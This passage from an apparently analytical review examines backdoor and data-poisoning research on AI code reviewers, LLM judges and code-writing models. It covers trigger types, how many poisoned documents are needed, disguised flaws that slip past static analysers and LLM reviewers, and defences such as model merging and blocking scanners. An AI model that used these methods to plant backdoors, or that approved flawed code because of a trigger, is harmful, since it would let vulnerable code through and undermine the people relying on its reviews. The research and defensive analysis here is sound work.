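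(s − b) / (1 − b) = 14.0 / 43.3 ≈ 32%.

The poisoned detector missed about a third of what it would otherwise have caught. This is a real loss and a fair description of the attack, but it is much less dramatic than "70.7% success".

The same success rate would be far more serious on a good detector. If an unpoisoned detector passed only 50 of the 1,000 functions, a poisoned one that passed 707 would let through 657 more flaws. Lee and colleagues' clone detection results are a real example. The attacker wants the model to classify two matching functions as non-matching, a mistake an unpoisoned model makes only about 8% of the time. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the fixed-condition trigger raised that rate by more than 85 points, to 93.6%.

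Even after correcting for the weak baseline, the attack removed about 93% of the correct answers in clone detection, against 32% in defect detection. Part of the reason for the remaining gap may be that the clone dataset is larger, so 0.1% of it was 80 examples instead of 21.

For code repair, the attack counts as successful only if the model produces the attacker's exact patch. An unpoisoned model practically never does this, so there is no baseline to subtract from the success rate. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, or 93 examples, the fixed-condition trigger worked 84.8% of the time. The raw success rate can therefore be accurate for code repair but badly misleading for another task in the same paper.

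Lee and colleagues' baselines also show how much the triggers alone affect an unpoisoned detector. Its miss rate ranged from 50.8% with the fixed assertion to 63.4% with renaming, although neither trigger changes what the code does, so the detector seems to respond partly to how code looks. A researcher who compared the renaming attack with the assertion baseline would wrongly attribute about 13 percentage points of the miss rate to the poisoning instead of the renaming.

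An attacker also gains less from poisoning these detectors because they are already weak. More than half of the flawed functions could get past one without any poisoning, and no sensible project would let such a detector approve code alone. The first of the five premises, that people rely on the verdict, therefore does not hold for this model.

The problem extends beyond CodeBERT. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) asked a three-billion-parameter coding model whether code was vulnerable. Across eight types of flaw, the model recognised between 35% and 67% of the vulnerable samples, which is close to guessing. Kumar's SWE-PRBench results suggest that much stronger models also have a high baseline miss rate on broader review tasks. This rate probably differs from one type of flaw to another.

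### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to score the output of another because it's cheaper than paying people. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker could poison the judge so that it favours the attacker's own model. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on these judges, describes *BadJudge* as the first formal study of backdoors in them. The attacker poisons the judge and trains a second model to put the trigger in everything it writes. An attacker who poisoned a code reviewer and then submitted code containing the trigger would have much the same control over both the reviewer and the code it reviews.

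The main judge was Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100,000 examples of text with written feedback and a score from 1 to 5. They then had it score a Llama 3 model's answers to 80 standard prompts. The answers were poor. GPT-4o-mini, used as an independent reference, gave them an average score of about 1.6.

The experiment tested attackers with three levels of access. Someone who plants text on the web controlled only the inputs, a malicious annotator controlled the inputs and labels, and someone who publishes a poisoned model controlled everything, including which examples to poison. The triggers were a rare word, a style of writing and a type of sentence structure. The table below shows how the share of answers that received the top score changed when 10% of the judge's training data was poisoned. The first figure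 in each cell is the unpoisoned baseline.

| What the attacker controls | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 0% → 1.3% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Inputs and labels | 0% → 25.0% | 13.8% → 85.0% | 0% → 10.0% |
| Everything | 0% → 93.8% | 5.0% → 62.5% | 5.0% → 87.5% |

An unpoisoned judge seldom gives bad answers full marks, so the baselines here are low and nearly all of the success in the bottom row comes from the poison. The average score in that row rose from 1.5–1.8 to 4.0–4.9.

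The top row is the most relevant to text planted on the web, and it shows a much weaker effect. With the rare word, the average score rose from 1.31 to 2.33, but only one answer in 80 received full marks. With the other two triggers, the average score fell slightly. The writing-style trigger, unusually, did better with partial access than with full access.

In the paper's best-known result, poisoning 1% of the data raised the attacker's score from 1.4 to 4.6 out of 5, and the judge gave full marks 81.2% of the time. The attacker had full access and used the rare word as the trigger, which is the easiest one for a defender to notice. One per cent of the training set was about 1,000 examples, far more than the 21 in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The result shows that poisoning a small share of the data can be enough for someone who controls the training, but it is much weaker evidence of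 what an outsider could do.

Qwen and Llama models were also vulnerable when the attacker had full access and poisoned 10% of the data. Their judges gave the top score 90.0% and 78.8% of the time, respectively, up from 0% and 1.3%. Results were less consistent for judges that choose the better of two answers. When the attacker had full access, the judge preferred the attacker's answer 95.0% of the time, up from 22.5%. When the attacker controlled only inputs and labels, the rate went from 27.5% to 25.0%, so the attack had no useful effect.

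Tong and colleagues also tried the opposite attack, in which the judge marks down a competitor. With full access, it succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, a higher rate than the attacks that raised the attacker's own score. But the competitor's answers were also poor, and the unpoisoned judge already gave them the lowest score 69% to 81% of the time. The poison added 15 to 31 percentage points, compared with 58 to 94 for the attacks that raised the attacker's own score.

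In the experiment most like a security check, Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data of a Llama guard model, a small model that decides whether a prompt is toxic. The paper is inconsistent about how often the poisoned guard let toxic prompts through, giving 89% in the abstract, both 82.9% and 83.9% in the text, and 82.87% in the results table. The table also shows that the guard let through 45.03% before poisoning, so poisoning raised the rate by about 38 percentage points and reduced the number of toxic prompts caught by roughly 69%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 92.7% both before and after, so a routine test would not have revealed the poisoning.

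The judge's input included the instruction that the model had answered and a scoring guide, as well as the answer. With full access, a trigger in the instruction produced the top score 60.0% of the time, and a trigger in the scoring guide did so 67.5% of the time. A code reviewer similarly reads a description of the change and perhaps the project's guidelines, so checking only the code for unusual features could miss a trigger placed elsewhere.

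### Averaging two judges

Tong and colleagues propose model merging as a defence against their own attack. In model merging, a developer averages the weights of two models that started from the same base. They merged a judge that scores single answers with one that compares pairs. Developers already do this to get one judge that does both tasks, so the defence adds little work. The developer also doesn't need to know the trigger.

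The table compares merging with two alternatives for the rare-word attack with full access. The last column shows how often the judge gave ordinary answers exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini did.

| Judge | Top score given to triggered answers | Average score | Agreement on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 0% | 1.51 | 42.5% |
| Poisoned, no defence | 93.8% | 4.90 | 45.0% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 75.0% | 4.65 | 25.0% |
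| Further fine-tuning on clean data | 6.3% | 2.79 | 35.0% |
| Merging | 0% | 1.62 | 53.8% |

Merging removed the backdoor in this test, and the judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini more often than before. Further fine-tuning came close to merging on the top scores, but the average score remained well above normal, and the developer needs data known to be clean. The worked examples had little effect on the backdoor and made the judge worse.

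Some simple algebra helps to explain when merging should work. Call the base model's weights θ₀, and the changes made by the two rounds of fine-tuning d₁ and d₂. The two models are θ₀ + d₁ and θ₀ + d₂, and their average is

θ₀ + (d₁ + d₂)/2.

Merging halves the effect of each round of fine-tuning on the weights. If only the first round was poisoned, the backdoor is half as strong and may be too weak to determine the verdict. If both rounds contained the same poison, the two halves could add up to the original strength. Merging still worked when Tong and colleagues combined two poisoned models, which is encouraging, although the algebra doesn't guarantee that result.

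Merging two models fine-tuned from the same compromised base model should leave the base model's backdoor largely in place, because the average includes the base weights θ₀ at full strength. A developer would need some assurance about the base model before relying on merging.

Merging also did not reduce the small effect achieved by an attacker with access only to inputs. The average score went from 2.33 to 2.38, and agreement on ordinary answers fell from 55.0% to 35.0%. These results come from 80 prompts and one trigger, and the attacker had not tried to make the attack survive merging. Merging still seems worth testing as a low-effort precaution for an organisation that fine-tunes its own reviewers from a trusted base. Training those reviewers on different data would make them less likely to share the same poison.

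### How far this carries over to a 2026 reviewer

The most obvious difference is model size. CodeBERT has 125 million parameters, the largest defect detector in these experiments has three billion, and the poisoned judges have at most about eight billion. Researchers have been slow to move to larger models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, still used CodeBERT for its preliminary attack experiments.

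Ye and colleagues argue that a model's size doesn't make it immune, because their attack did as well on the three-billion-parameter model as on smaller ones. The evidence for this is thin. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack success rates on the three defect detectors were 95.5%, 95.5% and 96.5%. At that level of poisoning, almost every attack attempt succeeds, so a moderate difference in resistance wouldn't show up. The experiments also don't show whether models hundreds of times larger would be as vulnerable. Lee and colleagues are more cautious and list larger code models as an open question.

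Whether a reviewer was trained on labelled examples or only given instructions probably affects its vulnerability to poisoning more than its size does. A defect detector learns what counts as flawed almost entirely from its labelled examples, so a few wrong labels can have a large effect. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on an organisation's old code changes and verdicts is similar, so the experiments are reasonably good evidence about its risks. A general model that is only given instructions has no comparable set of verdicts to alter, so an attacker would have to influence the model's own training instead.

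A detector also has a narrower task than a modern reviewer. It sees one function and chooses between two labels, so the trigger may be a sizeable part of what it reads. A modern reviewer can read a whole repository, run the tests, call other tools and explain its conclusion, so a small stylistic feature in one file may have less influence on its review. The research gives little idea of how much less. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, most existing benchmarks for backdoors in language models focus on classification tasks.

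Running tests is a limited safeguard. Tests mostly check that a program does what its users want, and insecure code often does that too, as it did in Roesner and Kohno's experiments. A poisoned reviewer would find it hard to dismiss a failing test, but an attacker would choose a flaw that doesn't make any test fail. A separate security scanner would help more, provided its findings can block a merge even when the reviewer disagrees.

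Requiring a judge to explain its verdict is not much protection by itself. Tong and colleagues' judges wrote feedback as well as a score, and the backdoor still worked. An explanation does give a person something to check, and a poisoned reviewer would have to write something plausible about flawed code. But this only helps if somebody reads the explanation, and perhaps nobody will where an AI approval is enough to merge a change.

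A poisoned model can also mislead people who make the final decision themselves. Some review tools show a human reviewer an AI-written summary of each pull request, which gives an impression of whether the change is safe. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found that backdoor attacks on models that write such summaries still had a high success rate when less than 0.01% of the data was poisoned. A person who trusted a poisoned summary might approve a flawed change even if no AI reviewer had given a verdict.

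As reviewers improve, an equally effective backdoor can do more damage, so the problem is worse for modern reviewers. A backdoor in a weak detector changes little because the detector already misses most flaws. In a reviewer that normally catches 90% of serious flaws, a backdoor can hide many that would otherwise be caught, and people have better reasons to rely on that reviewer.

Two newer papers test large language models on tasks closer to review, but neither tests the effect of poisoned training data on a model that judges code. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) tests poisoned language models on three tasks, including the manipulation of peer review, which is relevant to judging text but not code. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) has a vulnerability detection task in which the attacker wants the model to answer "safe" whenever the trigger is present. The test covers 11 types of vulnerability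 with 47 samples, so a single sample changes the result by about two percentage points. More importantly, the attacker puts this backdoor in the instructions of a customised model and doesn't alter the training data, so a defender who could read the instructions might find it.

The survey of attacks on judges describes another attack that doesn't involve the training data. An attacker who can edit the scoring guide can steer a judge's preferences with wording changes that look ordinary. If developers then use those preferences to train other models, those models pick up the bias. For a code reviewer, the equivalent would be a change to the project's review guidelines. Projects should probably protect the guidelines at least as carefully as the code, since editing them is much easier than poisoning a model.

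The published evidence is weakest for the strongest commercial reviewers. *AKRASIA* (2026), which concerns backdoor attacks on code models that reason before answering, describes attacks through training data, fine-tuning and altered weights as not applicable to closed models that customers can reach only through an online service. Customers cannot edit the weights of these models, but the claim is too broad for training data, because the companies that make closed models also train on public text and code, and Graf and colleagues' estimates suggest that some planted text would survive the usual filters.

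Only the developer of a closed model can train it twice, once with poisoned data and once without, and compare the two versions. Because outsiders can't run this experiment, the lack of published backdoors in these reviewers is not good evidence that they resist poisoning.

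## Experiments on models that write code, and what carries over to reviewers

Most published research on poisoning code models concerns models that write code, from autocomplete tools that finish a line to agents that fix bugs. When poisoned, these models add flaws to a program, whereas a poisoned reviewer fails to report flaws that are already there. The recent experiments use much larger models than the experiments on defect detectors do, and some use code from real projects, so it matters how far their findings apply to reviewers.

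*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls training and hands over a finished model. The best-known recent results come from model poisoning.

### Poisoned autocomplete, 2020 to 2024

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) began this line of research with *You Autocomplete Me*. They trained two autocomplete models, one based on GPT-2 and one on a design called Pythia, on 2,800 popular Python projects plus at least 800 files of their own. The poisoning was triggerless, meaning that the models were supposed to suggest an insecure option wherever a programmer has to make a particular security choice. In the GPT-2 model, an insecure encryption mode became the top suggestion in 100% of the test files, up from 0%, and an outdated connection protocol went from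 2.2% to 90.5%. The Pythia model never made the insecure encryption mode its top suggestion. Accuracy on other code hardly changed in either model.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to confine the bad suggestions to chosen projects. This was much easier with model poisoning, where the attacker controls the weights, than with data poisoning. With data poisoning, the insecure encryption mode was the GPT-2 model's top suggestion 49.5% of the time in the targeted projects, but also 22.0% of the time elsewhere. With model poisoning, the figures were 73.6% and 0.3%.

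A defender could find many of those poisoned files by scanning the training data for insecure code. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, designed attacks to survive such a scan. They poisoned 0.2% of the fine-tuning files for a model with 350 million parameters, then generated ten completions for each test prompt. A simple attack like the earlier one produced at least one insecure completion out of ten for 41.9% of the prompts. The TrojanPuzzle attack, which keeps the most suspicious part of the insecure code out of the training data, did so for 20.4%. Aghakhani and colleagues think the less explicit pattern was harder for the model to learn. A reviewer usually gives one verdict, so counting any prompt with at least one insecure completion makes the attacks look more effective than they would be against a reviewer. The share of all completions that were insecure would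 be a closer comparison.

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeBreaker, an attack that disguises a flaw both in the training files and in the code that the model later writes. The researchers put 160 poisoned files among 80,000 training files for a 350-million-parameter model. With a written comment as the trigger, 185 of 400 completions contained the flaw, against 1 of 400 without the trigger. With an unrelated line of code as the trigger, the counts were 161 with it and 80 without, so that backdoor was much less selective.

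The disguised flaws also got past most automated checks. Yan and colleagues tested 15 kinds of flaw on five static analysers, which search code for known problems without running it. For each kind of flaw that an analyser had a rule for, between 62% and 100% of the disguised samples passed. In a separate test on 30 flaws, GPT-4 no longer reported the original problem in 27 and raised new warnings about the other three. Yan and colleagues had tuned the disguises against GPT-4, so the results for two models they had not used for tuning are more informative. Llama 3 missed 29 of the 30 flaws and Gemini Advanced missed 25. GPT-4 also raised false alarms on 33 of 40 harmless snippets with similar-looking code, so some of its warnings probably had little to do with the flaws.

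Nobody had poisoned those three models. An attacker who can disguise a flaw this well has less reason to corrupt the reviewer. However, Yan and colleagues published these tests in 2024, and current models may be much harder to fool.

### Code style as a trigger

The attacker in a code-writing experiment usually can't edit the victim's code, so the trigger must already be in it. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used an automatic code formatter's layout as the trigger, so a developer who uses that formatter supplies the trigger unknowingly. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model about 250 times the size of CodeBERT.

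Tran and colleagues made a separate poisoned model for each of five flaws. The table shows how often the original and the poisoned model wrote the flaw when the trigger was present.

| Flaw | Synthetic tests | Real code where the flaw is relevant | Real code in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to check user input | 1.9% → 94.9% | 3.4% → 90.9% | 0.3% → 46.8% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 15.7% → 87.6% | 3.5% → 64.8% | 0.3% → 29.8% |
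| User input run as a system command | 16.9% → 93.0% | 0% → 80.9% | 0% → 30.8% |
| Attacker's script run in a web page | 15.6% → 94.1% | 0.3% → 95.2% | 0% → 83.2% |
| User input that alters a database query | 10.4% → 67.2% | 4.2% → 35.3% | 0% → 1.0% |

The 95% in the paper's abstract is the top left result, which covers one flaw on synthetic tests. On randomly chosen real code, the rate was about half that, perhaps because many programs have no natural place for the flaw. The database flaw almost disappeared on that code. Still, most rates rose far above their low baselines, so the poisoning clearly worked.

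The abstract also reports "less than a 5% drop" on two standard coding tests, but the detailed results include larger drops. The model with the 95% result fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on one test and from 90.5% to 83.6% on the other, and the model for the database flaw lost 11.6 points on the first test. A buyer who also ran the tests on the original model might notice drops of this size but wouldn't learn the cause from them.

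Tran and colleagues counted code as vulnerable only when CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, flagged it. Every successful attack in the table therefore produced a flaw that a project running CodeQL with the same rules would have found. Asking the model for secure code was no substitute for this check, because the attack's success rate for unchecked user input stayed at 94.9% even when the prompt said the code had to be free of that flaw.

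The style trigger also did better than a fixed phrase from Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments, which reached 84.0% on the same synthetic test. The attack worked on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters too, where triggered prompts produced the flaws about 60 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. Size evidently does little to protect a model from someone who controls its fine-tuning. The experiments don't show whether an outsider could do the same by planting files, because the attacker in Tran and colleagues' study trains the model and then publishes it.

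### A marker in Linux kernel fixes

AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, tested whether a model could behave differently for a single project. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes how the company altered five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM by adding one adapter to each. The models, which have between 8 billion and 117 billion parameters, had to repair a vulnerability in the code they were given.

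All five models added a harmless marker to all 613 fixes for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and to none of the 328 fixes for other code. Of the kernel tests, 463 involved four files that AISLE had kept out of the training data. The unaltered models never produced the marker. The requested repair was correct every time. Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

These results come from AISLE's own tests, and the company is developing defences against this kind of attack, so it has an interest in the threat looking serious. The models also got their perfect scores on an easier task than inserting a real vulnerability. The marker was the same line every time, while a real vulnerability has to fit the code around it, and the two published examples are functions of only six lines. The models' selectivity is more interesting. The marker never appeared in tests on code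 from other operating-system kernels, even though that code was written in the same language and for similar purposes.

Anyone who read the changes closely would see the marker. But as Mada points out, a reviewer who checked only whether the patch fixed the bug would approve it.

### One poisoned base model, several jobs

None of the experiments above required a poisoned model to give a verdict on code. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared giving verdicts with writing code in *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*. They put backdoors into two small base models, PLBART and CodeT5, and then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer might. Of the five fine-tuning tasks, two require a verdict and three require writing code.

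For the writing tasks, Li and colleagues measured success in two ways. The looser measure counts an attack as successful if the model made the attacker's change to one statement. The stricter one also requires the rest of the function to be correct. The ranges below cover both models and every type of change tested.

| Task | Attacker's verdict, or attacker's change to one statement | Attacker's change, with the rest of the function correct |
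|---|---|---|
| Judging whether code is defective | 98.7–100% | – |
| Judging whether two programs do the same thing | 98.0–99.4% | – |
| Translating between Java and C# | 53.8–99.8% | 19.6–61.3% |
| Repairing Java code | 36.8–92.7% | 3.6–18.5% |
| Writing Java from a description | 12.8–83.8% | 5.4–13.1% |

The verdicts were easier to corrupt than the code. The last column exaggerates the difference, because these models were poor at some of the writing tasks even without an attack. On the harder set of repairs, for example, the backdoored CodeT5 produced exactly the right function only 6.6% of the time with no trigger present. But even on the looser measure, the attacks on writing mostly succeeded much less often than the attacks on verdicts.

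The paper gives no unpoisoned baseline for the verdicts, but we can estimate one for defect detection. One trigger forced the answer "defective" and another forced "not defective", and both worked at least 98.7% of the time. An unpoisoned detector can give only one of those answers for each function, so the rates at which it gives them should add up to about 100%, or average about 50%, provided that the triggers themselves have little effect. The poison would then add nearly 50 percentage points on average, which is about the most it could add.

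This is the most direct comparison of the two jobs, but the model gave its verdict through a separate classifying layer attached to it. Li and colleagues say the backdoor would not activate if the model wrote its label as text, which is how a reviewer based on a large language model normally gives its verdict.

They also built the verdict backdoor and the writing backdoors separately, with different triggers. The experiment therefore shows that a single download can contain both, but not that a model poisoned to write bad code will also approve it.

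### What carries over to reviewers

The safest finding to apply to reviewers is that a model can learn to respond to a subtle feature of the code it reads, since reviewing and writing both start with reading code. The experiments used a project's identity, a formatting style and a type of security decision as conditions for the bad behaviour, and none of these depends on what the model has to produce afterwards. An attacker targeting a reviewer may even have an advantage, because whoever submits a pull request also writes the code that the reviewer reads.

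It is also likely that someone who controls a model's fine-tuning could train it to give false approvals at least as easily as to insert flaws. Fendley and colleagues distinguish attacks that aim for a fixed output from those whose output only has to meet some condition. "Approve" is a fixed output, whereas a vulnerability has to fit the program and work when it runs. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, about 15% of the malicious code from the most heavily disguised version of CodeBreaker did not work. TrojanPuzzle's lower success rate also suggests that false approvals would be easier to install, as does Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's finding that models learned a fixed answer more readily than a modified one.

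The risk from downloaded models also applies to reviewers, because developers build them from the same base models as tools that write code. Tran and colleagues poisoned a Qwen2.5-Coder model used to write code, and *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) describes fine-tuning a smaller model from the same family to write security assessments.

### What is only suggestive

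It is not known whether a backdoor that affects the code a model writes would also affect its reviews. There is some evidence that writing and reviewing code are fairly separate abilities. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports on a test in which models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable, and they caught 70 of them (78.7%). A poisoned model might likewise flag its own bad code when asked to review it. But the models tested were not poisoned, and the test included no sound code, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Models also share many of their mistakes, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes, so a second model is not automatically an independent check.

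The amounts of poison in these experiments don't carry over to a specialised reviewer, because its training data is different. *SecureReviewer* (2025) presents a model fine-tuned on examples of security reviews. Its F1 score for detecting issues, which combines coverage and precision, was 17% higher than that of the best alternative. Files that train a model to write insecure code contain no verdicts, so it is unclear how many of them it would take to change such a reviewer's judgement, or whether any number would. Lee and colleagues' work on mislabelled functions is a better guide. Other reviewers are general models without special training. In the *SecureReviewer* tests, one such model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 21.84 for the quality of its comments, slightly above the 21.31 of the fine-tuned CodeReviewer. An attacker would have to influence a reviewer like that through its general training,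 as with a model that writes code.

The success rates don't carry over directly either, because the baselines differ. Tran and colleagues' original model wrote the chosen flaw in at most 17% of triggered cases, whereas unpoisoned reviewers approve flawed code much more often. According to *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters tend to call code secure when asked directly. If such a model approved 60% of flawed changes before poisoning, a backdoor that raised the figure to 95% would add 35 percentage points, compared with the 93 points added in the best-known result from *Poison with Style*.

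A project can also limit the damage from a false approval by using a scanner that can block a merge whatever the reviewer decides. Giving the scanner's findings to the reviewer and relying on the reviewer's verdict may be less safe. In *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review*, three fine-tuned models received prompts that contained the correct verdict and the evidence for it. The best model gave the correct verdict 96.6% of the time, and the worst 43.7%.

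In one respect, a poisoned reviewer is harder to catch than a poisoned model that writes code. The writing model's flaws appear in its code, where other tools can find them. CodeScan, presented in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), looks for poisoning by checking the code a model generates for vulnerabilities. A reviewer may produce only an approval, which looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so a defender needs another source to show that the code was flawed.

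The experiments on code-writing models are good evidence that large code models can learn hidden conditions. They are only indirect evidence of how often a poisoned reviewer would approve code it should have rejected, because none of them compared the approvals of a poisoned reviewer with those of an unpoisoned one.

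## How much poisoned data is needed and whether its effect lasts

An attacker who publishes poisoned text cannot control how much other text a developer collects. An attack that needs a fixed share of the training data therefore gets harder as datasets grow, while one that needs a fixed number of documents gets easier, because a larger dataset offers more places to plant them.

### From a share of the data to a number of documents

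Researchers used to describe the size of an attack mostly as a percentage of the training data. For example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, large models should be safer, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens (word fragments) for each parameter, which gives 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. If a poisoned document has about 1,680 tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the data takes roughly 7,000 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one.

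Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, following the 20-token rule for each size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. For each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they ran every combination three times.

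The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and took a rise of more than 50 as a sign of visibly garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made no clear difference to the attack's success.

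For the 13-billion-parameter model, the dose works out as follows:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016% of the data.

For the 600-million-parameter model, the same 420,000 tokens are 0.0035% of the data. An attacker following the 0.1% rule would have prepared about 600 times as many documents as the attack on the large model needed.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by clean ones. It probably also matters that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so a billion extra clean documents don't train the model to respond differently when the trigger appears.

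The same pattern held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and varied the whole dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked. They fitted this formula to the results, where s is the attack success rate, n the number of examples in total and p the number of poisoned ones:

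s = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

According to the formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000, so an attacker needs only about four more when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the general shape is more reliable than the exact numbers. In a similar experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a backdoor that switched the language of the answer took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Changing only the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model's parameters, shifted the number needed from 20 to 90.

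### Harder behaviours

These results are limited as evidence about code review. Gibberish and a change of language are crude behaviours, while a false approval is a wrong judgement about a particular piece of code. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small by 2026 standards. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and it isn't obvious how complex a reviewer's fixed "approve" is.

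In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more demanding backdoor, meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent issued the attacker's command for 92.7% of prompts with one trigger and 10.5% with another, while unpoisoned agents never issued it.

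A prompt counted as a success here if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. As with the autocomplete attacks, this measure overstates how often the attack would succeed against a reviewer that gives one verdict. A rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts is compatible with a rate of about 8% per attempt.

The amount of poisoned data was also far larger than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts on the 4-billion-parameter model, with the weaker trigger and one training run for each. The success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% of the data poisoned, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005%. The smallest amount was 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which is slightly more text than was enough to make a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish. Single runs are noisy, and the smallest amount had a higher success rate than the middle one, but the fall from 20% to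 about 1% is probably real. The number of documents needed can be nearly constant for one behaviour, but it evidently isn't the same for every behaviour.

Poisoning 0.1% of the training data would take about 500,000 documents of the same length. At the 0.13% rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, an outsider would have to try nearly 400 million web pages to plant that many, compared with at most a million to plant 250.

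### Where the share still matters

Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned text, and their results allow a rough check of whether the amount of poisoned text or its share of the training data matters more. The text favoured one company over a competitor and contained no trigger. The researchers measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. They poisoned the same shares of the data at every model size, so the larger models were trained on more poisoned text. The table pairs models trained on similar amounts of poisoned text, with the amounts calculated from the researchers' figures. It gives the shift in this measure, in percentage points, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size.

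| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01% poisoned: +9.5 | 709 million parameters, 0.001% poisoned: +11.1 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million parameters, 0.01% poisoned: +16.0 | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.001% poisoned: +11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million parameters, 0.1% poisoned: +18.6 | 709 million parameters, 0.01% poisoned: +17.6 |

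The poisoned share differs by a factor of ten within each row, yet the shifts are close in two rows and not far apart in the third. By contrast, with the share held at 0.001%, the shift ranged from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The amount of poisoned data therefore seems to predict the effect better than the share does, at least before any later training.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found the opposite for a more covert attack. They fine-tuned models on short, ordinary-looking answers written by a second model that had been told to favour a particular subject. The trained models came to favour that subject too, even though the researchers had filtered out references to it. In tests on Gemma 3, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, a share of 40% in both cases. Few attackers could supply 40% of a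 developer's dataset unless the developer downloaded it from them.

One possible explanation is that clean data weakens poisoned data only when the two conflict. Ordinary web text seldom compares the two companies in Graf and colleagues' experiment, and it doesn't contain Souly and colleagues' trigger. In the covert attack, however, every clean answer is an example of how to respond without the bias. If this is right, triggerless poisoning of a reviewer would be harder than planting a backdoor in one. If an attacker wanted a reviewer to approve a common type of flaw, every correct rejection of that flaw in the training data would weaken the poison.

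Clean data can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a trigger was present. These examples had no effect on their own, but when the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the model answered in German 72% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

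In the poisoned examples, the trigger and the task always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them the behaviour belongs to. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger settle the question. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model, in which the fraction of the behaviour that the student learns is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC)).

P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%. The term c/P doesn't depend on the clean data, so an attack with too few poisoned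 examples will fail however much clean data there is. In the experiment, the minimum was about 500 poisoned examples.

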